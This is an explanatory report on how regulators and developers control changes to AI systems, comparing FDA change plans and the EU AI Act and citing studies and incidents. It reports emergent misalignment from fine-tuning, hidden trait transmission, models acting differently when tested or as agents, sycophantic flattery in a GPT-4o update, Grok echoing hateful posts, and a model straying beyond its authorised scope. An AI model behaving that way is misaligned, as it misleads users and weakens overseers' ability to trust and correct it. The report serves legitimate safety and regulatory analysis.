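*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what FDA wants, and FDA reissued it in August 2025. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the new edition has the same three parts and still requires a new submission for changes outside the plan. Because the document is guidance, a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

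The plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each change and the reason for it. FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Examples are retraining to reduce errors, making the software work with more types of scanner, and improving it for a group of patients within the population FDA has already authorised. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers limit how much those updates can change the device.

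The modification protocol then covers data, retraining, testing and release. The manufacturer explains how it will collect new data and establish the right answer for each case, for example by asking several radiologists. It must keep the test data away from the people developing the model, and should generally collect that data from different sites than the training data. The protocol also identifies which parts of the model may change and what will prompt retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data.

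The manufacturer sets the test measures, statistical methods and pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original can reveal a gradual decline in which each step looks acceptable on its own. The American nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, has no fixed reference point of this kind.

If a new version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release that version. It may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Once a version passes, the manufacturer follows the protocol for installing it, telling users about it and monitoring its performance. FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

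In the last part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients, and explains how the tests address those risks. It then considers how the changes would affect one another and their combined effect. A device manufacturer therefore has to think about cumulative change before making the first change, whereas an offshore operator often discovers it afterwards. However, the manufacturer can only do this for changes it has planned.

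FDA authorises the plan together with the device. If FDA has unresolved objections to the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and still get the device authorised. Later amendments to the plan generally need a new submission, so a manufacturer generally cannot lower its own acceptance criteria without FDA review.

### What a plan cannot cover

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. FDA also believes planned changes should generally stay within the "indications for use", which specify the condition and patients the device is for, because it would struggle to judge in advance whether the device would be safe for other conditions or patients. It allows exceptions, such as use with an additional component.

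In FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of software that helps doctors assess skin lesions could plan to run it on more smartphones, provided their cameras met a minimum specification. The maker would need a new submission to use a heat-sensing camera that the plan did not mention, or to offer the software directly to patients. The version for patients might use the same model, but no doctor would be there to question a wrong answer.

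### When a change departs from the plan

A change is consistent with the plan if the plan describes it and the manufacturer followed the protocol. If the plan does not describe the change, the manufacturer has to work out whether the ordinary rules require a submission. If the plan describes the change but the manufacturer did not follow the protocol, FDA considers a new submission likely.

The manufacturer must follow the protocol even when the results look good. In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different method to establish the correct answers the software is tested against. The company needs a new submission because FDA had agreed to a pass mark for a test that used the original method.

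Releasing a significant change outside the plan can make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can seek a court order against the company or have the devices seized. A manufacturer does not have to make a planned change.

The manufacturer still decides whether a change fits the plan, and FDA does not check before release. FDA expects the company's next submission to summarise the changes made under the plan, but does not intend to reassess them. This resembles the self-classification that went wrong at San Onofre. However, a device maker mostly has to establish whether a new version met a numerical threshold set in advance, which leaves less room to reach a convenient answer than judging whether a change causes "more than a minimal increase".

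### How users find out

FDA recommends that the labelling state that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer should describe what it changed, the data it used and how well the device now performs. The labelling should not describe planned changes that the user's version doesn't yet have. FDA also recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, leaving out trade secrets.

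New versions of many devices also need a new identifying code, so a hospital can tell which version read a particular scan. In its list of questions for manufacturers, FDA asks whether they will rerun old patient data on the updated model and tell users if the results differ in a way that matters for treatment.

### An X-ray reader retrained three times

FDA describes a hypothetical device that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. FDA's example uses letters instead of percentages, so all the numbers here are illustrative.

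The device's sensitivity is the share of misplaced tubes it flags, and its specificity is the share of correctly placed tubes it does not flag. Suppose the original version has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 88%. Its authorised plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on new X-rays from the same types of machine. Each new version must show a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 85%.

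A test on a limited number of X-rays gives only an estimate, so the plan requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to meet these floors. The test set contains 1,000 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 2,000 with correctly placed ones.

| Retrained version | Sensitivity (lower end) | Specificity (lower end) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% (about 92%) | 87% (about 85.5%) | Passes, and the manufacturer can release it |
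| B | 91% (about 89%) | 88% (about 86.5%) | Fails, and the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan |
| C | 94% (about 92%) | 87% (about 85.5%) | Also detects collapsed lungs, which needs a new submission |

Version A misses 60 of the 1,000 misplaced tubes, compared with 80 for the original. It also raises 260 false alarms instead of 240, an increase the plan permits. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and keeps the test records.

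Version B scores above 90%, but the test is too small to rule out a true sensitivity below the required minimum. The manufacturer must record the failure and may try again with better training.

Repeated testing raises the chance that a model passes by luck. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has roughly a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test this way. If the manufacturer tested 20 such models independently, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. Developers can also learn the peculiarities of a test set they use repeatedly, and FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. A company that retrains every few weeks would need fresh test data or a stricter pass mark.

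Version C meets both floors, and tests show that it also detects collapsed lungs just as accurately. The manufacturer must still make a new submission before offering that feature, because FDA has never considered the device for that purpose and the plan contains no test for it.

Performance could also decline for some patients without this showing in the overall figures. Version A might do better on adults and worse on children, so FDA asks manufacturers to identify high-risk subgroups and evaluate them separately.

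### How common the plans are

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. Radiology suits the plans well because hospitals produce many images and experts can usually agree on what they show. These figures are for a single year and do not cover how many updates manufacturers have made under the plans or whether patients benefited.

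In the same study, only 26 of the 168 public device summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity, so outsiders often cannot tell whether even the original version of a device worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

One manufacturer has used its plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the manufacturer had to check that the new version was no worse for particular subgroups. This shows that a company can carry out such a plan, though one update is little evidence of how well the plans work in general.

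### The European Union's version

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or changes its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The description must be detailed and explain how the system will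 continue to comply.

The two articles don't match exactly. A provider that retrains its system by hand may not be able to use the exemption for systems that continue to learn, and would have to rely on the definition. "Foreseen" is also looser than FDA's standard, which requires the plan to specify the change. A provider might claim to have foreseen retraining in general without having said what the retraining would change.

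A bigger difference is that, for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It can therefore plan a change, decide that the plan is adequate and later decide that the change fits the plan, all without an outside body's agreement. The Act deals with general-purpose models separately.

### One intended use or thousands

The medical plan depends on FDA and the manufacturer agreeing beforehand what the device is for and how to count its mistakes. Neither is possible in the same way for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models). People use these models for programming, legal questions, companionship and much else, so no test set can represent all their uses. The chatbot in the earlier illustration may have failed every attack task its developer tried, but those results don't establish an error rate for cyberattacks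 in general.

Higher scores also don't always mean greater safety. Patients benefit if X-ray software finds more misplaced tubes without raising more false alarms, but a general-purpose model that gets better at programming may also get better at breaking into computers. A minimum performance requirement would allow that improvement however dangerous it became. A plan for such a model would also need to limit harmful abilities and require the developer to stop and resubmit if a new version exceeded the limit.

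Unplanned abilities are even harder to authorise in advance. One of FDA's examples is a hospital monitor that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains the monitor's model to improve its sensitivity and sees no improvement, but notices that the new model can predict instability before it begins. FDA would require a new submission because the manufacturer wants to add this ability to the device's indications for use.

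That trigger works for a device whose maker controls what it is sold to do. A chatbot's developer might never advertise a new ability to write malicious code, but users could discover and exploit it anyway. The trigger for a frontier model would have to be the ability itself, and the developer would have to search for abilities it had not planned, rather than rely on somebody happening to notice them, as in FDA's example.

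The FDA now faces some of these difficulties in medicine. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, generative devices are harder to confine to an intended use because they can accept open-ended questions and change through their prompts, guardrails or underlying model. MedTech Dive reported that they may also have too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

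The FDA is therefore considering whether to use an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, and whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. But an exam is informative about a doctor partly because people who can answer hard questions can usually handle easy ones, and AI models are less consistent in this way.

Many generative devices also run on a model made by another company, which may update it without following the device maker's plan. Monitoring may have to cover that model too, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA has suggested that model developers could file technical information directly with the agency. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker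 would still have to show that its device is safe.

The medical approach fits the narrower parts of a general-purpose system better than the model as a whole. The chatbot's filter, for instance, performs one task and has a measurable miss rate. A regulator could let the developer retrain the filter at any time, provided each version still blocked an agreed share of harmful requests in a test set that the developer's engineers had never seen. That permission would not cover a new checkpoint of the model behind the filter, because a test of the filter would not show what the new checkpoint could do if someone bypassed the filter.

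## Measuring how far checkpoints, fine-tunes and scaffolds change an AI system

Unlike the maker of software that reads X-rays, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot rely on a few pass marks agreed in advance. The developer has to find out how each change affected the system, and the amount of engineering involved is a poor guide to the size of the effect. In published experiments and incidents, a few dozen training steps or a few lines of instructions altered behaviour that nobody had meant to change.

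### Two checkpoints of one model

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

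AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI warned that its estimates can change with later iterations of a model, even without a new release.

Different versions of Mythos Preview shared the same name, which caused confusion. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some benchmark results came from an early internal checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version Anthropic gave to selected partners was much stronger.

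### What ten runs can establish

Fisher's exact test shows that AISI's figures are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was twice as good at The Last Ones. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the checkpoints were equally good.

The twenty runs included nine successes. There are 167,960 ways to distribute nine successes among twenty runs, and 25,200 of them give three to the first checkpoint and six to the second. Including the more lopsided splits brings the total to 31,060, and adding the mirror-image splits, which favor the first checkpoint, doubles it to 62,120. Dividing by 167,960 gives a p-value of about 0.37. Two identical checkpoints would differ by at least this much in more than a third of such comparisons. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they claim a difference.

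This does not show that the checkpoints were equally capable. The 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate extends from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each checkpoint would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in eight. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, AISI would need between 42 and 49 runs of each, depending on the formula. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 360 runs of each. Each run may use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so runs are expensive.

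Adding tasks also makes a change easier to detect. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, the rise from no successes to three has a p-value of about 0.21. An exact test that compares the checkpoints within each of the two simulations and combines the results gives about 0.07. The newer checkpoint was probably better, but a rule that required developers to act only after statistical proof of a change would have missed it. Such a rule would also reward developers for running small tests.

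When a test finds no deterioration, it makes sense to ask how large a deterioration it could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a way to answer this, based on how laboratories check their scales. The tester first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. The tester then fine-tunes the model on known proportions of harmful data to learn how small a shift the test's questions can detect. If a later comparison finds no change, the tester reports how large a change the test could have missed.

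Both versions answer the same questions, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Kaplan asks each question in six wordings but treats the six related answers as one unit, because counting them as independent results would make the test look more precise than it is. With a modest number of questions, Kaplan could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' variability rather than from the AI judge that scored the answers, so asking more questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge.

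### Fine-tunes that change unrelated behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programming answers that contained security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model sometimes recommended violence or claimed that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when they fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. The unrelated behaviour therefore depended on what the training examples implied, not just on further training.

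The misalignment rate depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected for producing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reported these figures and then repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about being betrayed by a trusted person, and used another AI model to score the completions. They compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code, so that the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning would not count as emergent misalignment.

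The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Of the 12 open models, only two showed it in both training runs, and both of those models had more than 200 billion weights. Another three showed it in only one run, although the two runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. A developer could thus follow the same recipe twice and get a significant shift in behaviour only once, which is a serious problem for any rule that grades a fine-tune by its recipe.

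Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment tended to appear late. In runs of about 40 training steps, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36, by which time the models had learned 93% of the intended task on average. They argue that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping early. However, the developer has to test several checkpoints to know when to stop.

The evidence on which models are vulnerable conflicts. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, making 104 fine-tunes. They tested eight behaviours, including deception and discrimination, and excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated how much of the possible deterioration had occurred:

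change = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

For example, if a model deceived users in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the change would be 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the change ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 across models, with no clear relationship to model size. These results show that smaller models are vulnerable to some kinds of data, and most of the 13 datasets were not about code. They don't refute the finding about models above 200 billion weights, since the largest model tested here had 70 billion.

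The largest and smallest effects may both be misleading. The most affected model also lost nearly seven percentage points on ordinary capability tests, so some of its bad answers may have come from reduced capability. The least affected model has an unusual design, and the training method may have changed less of it. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure the variation between seeds that Schreiber and Goldstein found.

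Other research casts doubt on how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misaligned models seemed to recover almost immediately after a few good examples mostly because of the length of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could move models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also improve or worsen behaviour unrelated to that data. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) describes one experiment in which training on programming examples improved a model's Python but increased its stereotype bias, and another in which fine-tuning improved the unrelated behaviour.

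A developer also can't reliably judge how much a fine-tune will change a model by reading the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. Researchers removed any sequence containing numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. This training could still make the second model misaligned, even though someone reviewing the dataset would have seen only lists of numbers.

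### Scaffolds and reasoning settings

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness let the model carry forward notes that it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories, using features that OpenAI had designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each reasoning setting:

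| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. It scored higher with the better harness and no reasoning than with the other harness and maximum reasoning. The better harness was also cheaper at every setting, so cost would not have discouraged anyone from switching to it.

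The effect of reasoning effort depended on the harness. Moving from low to maximum effort added 45 percentage points on the Standard harness but less than one on the other. Scores also did not rise steadily with effort, since low effort did worse than none. A developer that tests only a few settings cannot safely assume that untested settings would score between them.

These figures measure a change in ability, not risk, because puzzle games are not dangerous. A long cyberattack also requires keeping track of what has already been tried, so a harness that preserves this information could plausibly make a similar difference there. A safety case based on attacks run with a harness that discards this information would need new tests.

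Reasoning settings can affect a model's conduct as well as its ability. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers were no worse than those it gave after training on correct advice, until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. If safety tests were run only with reasoning on, an operator that turned it off to save money could expose a fault the tests had missed. The experiment covered only one small reasoning model, so the size of the effect in larger ones is unknown, but the result is a good reason to test both settings.

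### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

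OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including ones to make better use of feedback, the chatbot's memory of its users and newer data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

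The changes accumulated within a single release, and OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before launch. The tests missed the sycophancy because none of those used to approve releases measured it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, which is unsurprising because its fault was excessive agreeableness.

The best warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off but did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results from users and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let such concerns block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

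OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake, and OpenAI did not publish experiments that isolated the effect of each change. The account is still strong evidence against exempting "small" updates from review, because OpenAI had considered this update too subtle to announce proactively.

### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Somebody had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish the prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for another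 incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. This time xAI said a software update had accidentally restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Wccftech's *Grok Meltdown* quotes xAI as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

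xAI said it had found the responsible instructions by experiment, including by removing lines and observing the result. Willison (2025) reproduced the three lines it identified. They told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI found that the instruction about tone led Grok to echo hateful posts in a conversation instead of declining to respond. None of the lines asks for antisemitism, so a reviewer who read them without testing them could easily have approved them.

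xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions a few days earlier. The new text told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Nobody outside the company could test how much each set of instructions contributed.

For a safety case, the two incidents need different controls. The first was a failure of management of change, because an employee could alter the prompt without the required review. The second involved software that assembled the instructions, so a review of the published prompt might have missed the problem. A useful baseline would record the complete instructions that reach the model. An automatic comparison would raise an alarm whenever they changed, since a 16-hour incident would be over long before any scheduled review.

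### Model names, version numbers and safeguards

Reviewers can't learn much from a model's name about which parts of the system have changed. Anthropic released the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. A test of what the weights can do with all safeguards off applies to both, but reviewers have to test each product separately to find out whether users can get help with an attack. The name Mythos Preview, by contrast, covered several checkpoints of different ability. Kaplan cites a similar case in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's API, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

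Safeguards are often easier to compare than models if the tester counts failures. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and its replacement blocks 98%. The blocking rate has barely changed, but twice as many harmful requests get through. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 2,300 independent requests for each filter. A developer can run that test automatically and cheaply, but running 2,300 simulated network attacks would be impractical.

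Version numbers are no more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as the company's "most aligned model". Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This does not prove that the newer model behaved worse, since OpenAI might have made its tests stricter. Either way, a rule that required full review only when the whole number changed would have exempted GPT-6.1 Astra, even though OpenAI itself decided not to release it.

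### Compute, benchmarks and behavioural tests as signals

Training compute is attractive as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an auditor can check it afterwards. Some legal thresholds use it for those reasons. The fine-tuning experiments show how badly it can fail as a measure of change. Schreiber and Goldstein trained on 5,400 programming examples. If these averaged 500 tokens and the original model had learned from 10 trillion, the fine-tune would have used less than one three-millionth as much training data. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens for a given model, so any threshold set at a noticeable fraction of the original compute would miss it. (The token counts are illustrative.)

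The control experiments are even stronger evidence against using compute as a proxy. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same settings. Those fine-tunes needed similar amounts of compute, but their average shift towards misaligned behaviour was near zero, so the difference came from what the data taught the model. Changing a prompt, a harness or a filter threshold may also require no training compute.

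It is still sensible to run more tests after a large amount of additional training, which may give a model new abilities, but a small amount of training does not justify skipping tests.

If the tester records the harness, the reasoning setting and the token limit, benchmark scores are much better evidence of a model's capability than of how it will behave. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B lost less than two percentage points on average across three capability benchmarks, but its average behavioural shift was the second largest of the eight models, at 0.306.

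Behavioural tests measure risk more directly, but an overall score can hide changes in particular behaviours. Averaged over the eight models, the fine-tunes on insecure code scored zero on Betley's eight questions, although discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the measure used by Domingues and colleagues. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour. The overall score tracked total misalignment quite well, so it can help decide which fine-tunes to examine first. It cannot show that a particular safety claim still holds, so a developer needs a separate test and limit for each behaviour on which the safety case relies.

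Even detailed tests can miss some faults. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Kaplan found no sign that this had affected the results but could not rule it out. Kaplan also describes an experiment in which a model looked aligned in conversations after safety training but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites research in which three remedies reduced emergent misalignment but did not eliminate it. What remained appeared only in certain contexts, which could include harmless prompts.

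Because of these weaknesses, the signals suit different decisions. A developer can use compute to decide when to test, and benchmarks to see whether dangerous abilities have grown. The developer then needs behavioural tests and expert judgement to check whether the model still acts as described in the safety case. None of the evidence supports omitting the other measures because one gives a reassuring result.

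### When only the testing changes

In July 2026, OpenAI published an experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already in use. The model scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness. When OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of discarding the oldest parts, the score rose to 38.3% with the same weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, already used both settings. Users therefore had access to a more capable system than the benchmark had measured.

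If the subject had been cyberattacks, the safety case would have been wrong from the start, and a rule triggered only by changes to the system would not have required a review.

Improved testing can also be mistaken for an improved model. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, the press widely compared its score of 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that the scores came from different harnesses and acknowledged that TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, which was used for Sol, Astra scored 62.7%. About 55 points of the 92-point gap therefore remain when both models use the same harness, and the other 37 come from testing Astra with a better one.

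Testers can't always compare models fairly and measure the most they can do with the same test. In one set of cyber tests, AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare results over several years. It acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do. Without the token limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate the length of task they can manage. A fixed test therefore works for tracking change, but a safety case that claims a model cannot do something needs a second test, with the strongest scaffold and largest budget that a capable attacker might use.

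Whenever that second test improves, the developer should run it on both the old and new versions. If only the new version succeeds, withholding that version keeps the ability from users. If both succeed, the ability was already available, and returning to the old version will not remove it.

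## Update triggers in AI law and developers' frameworks

In the European Union, California and New York, a developer can update a model without waiting for a regulator to accept its safety argument. Their laws require the developer to revise or publish a document after a sufficiently important change, but mostly let the developer decide which changes qualify. Developers' own policies once contained numerical triggers for new tests, but the companies have since loosened or dropped most of them.

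### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable models. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). The European Commission enforces these duties, including through fines, from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

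Providers can comply by signing a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out safety and security measures. Signatories promise, among other things, to give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This report is the nearest thing in the EU system to an AI safety case. The developer must justify its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A precise condition would work like the limit of 350 cracks at Hunterston B.

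The developer must update the report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples are:

- one of the conditions described in the report has occurred
- the model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute
- the model's uses, or the systems that contain it, have changed or will change materially
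- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- testing methods have improved materially, or new evidence suggests that the original assessment was materially wrong.

This is close to HSE's idea of material change, and it also covers new knowledge. The last example would apply to a discovery like OpenAI's about GPT-5.6 Sol's settings if the discovery concerned a dangerous ability. An accident with another company's model can also trigger an update if the two models are similar. The Code treats versions with different tools, fine-tuning or safeguards as one model and applies each duty to the relevant versions, so product names matter little.

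The Code does not define "materially", and the developer makes the first judgement.

### Deadlines for an update

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish a full risk assessment and update the Model Report before making the change available. If the trigger is something the developer has learned, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do both. The Code allows developers to reuse any parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so a full assessment doesn't have to repeat every test.

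The public may still get the new version before the AI Office sees the updated report. The developer must provide the report within five business days of confirming it, meaning of completing its own approval process. If a developer gives its chatbot a new tool on Monday 1 March 2027 and confirms the updated report that morning, the report is not due until the following Monday. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report first and delay the full one by up to 15 business days. Under Britain's offshore rules, by contrast, the change itself would have to wait for the regulator's acceptance.

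A developer must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe (explained below). A developer that relies on the first exception must still watch for other triggers, such as a newly published way around the chatbot's filter.

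Signatories also have a Framework, a company-wide document describing how they assess and reduce systemic risk. They must assess its adequacy and their compliance with it at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt either. During the drafting, industry had objected to six-monthly reports on these questions, arguing that the reports would take safety engineers away from their work to produce redundant documents. The Framework must also specify points at which the developer will run lighter tests, defined by such things as elapsed time, training compute or wider user access. The developer chooses and justifies these points, so the Code allows numerical triggers but does not require them.

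The Code's drafters recommended reviewing and updating it on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. Their statement is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text.

### Similarly safe models

Developers often release several models close in ability, and testing each one from the beginning would be wasteful. The Code therefore reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For such a model, the developer doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations, provide the six-monthly update, or publish a summary of the Model Report.

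Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for each systemic risk. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin or a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk. Finally, there must be no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other good reason to think it has risen.

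The benchmark condition is weak on its own, because fine-tuning can change how a model behaves while hardly affecting its scores. The third condition covers behaviour, but it counts only "known" differences, so a developer that does little behavioural testing will have few to count. The Code partly compensates for this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors and missing information.

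The reference model can be one that has been through the full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. This limits the risk of a long chain of models, each compared only with the one before. For a similar reason, the American rule on medical devices uses the version that the FDA reviewed as the reference. But the reference can also be any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have had the assessment the Code now requires.

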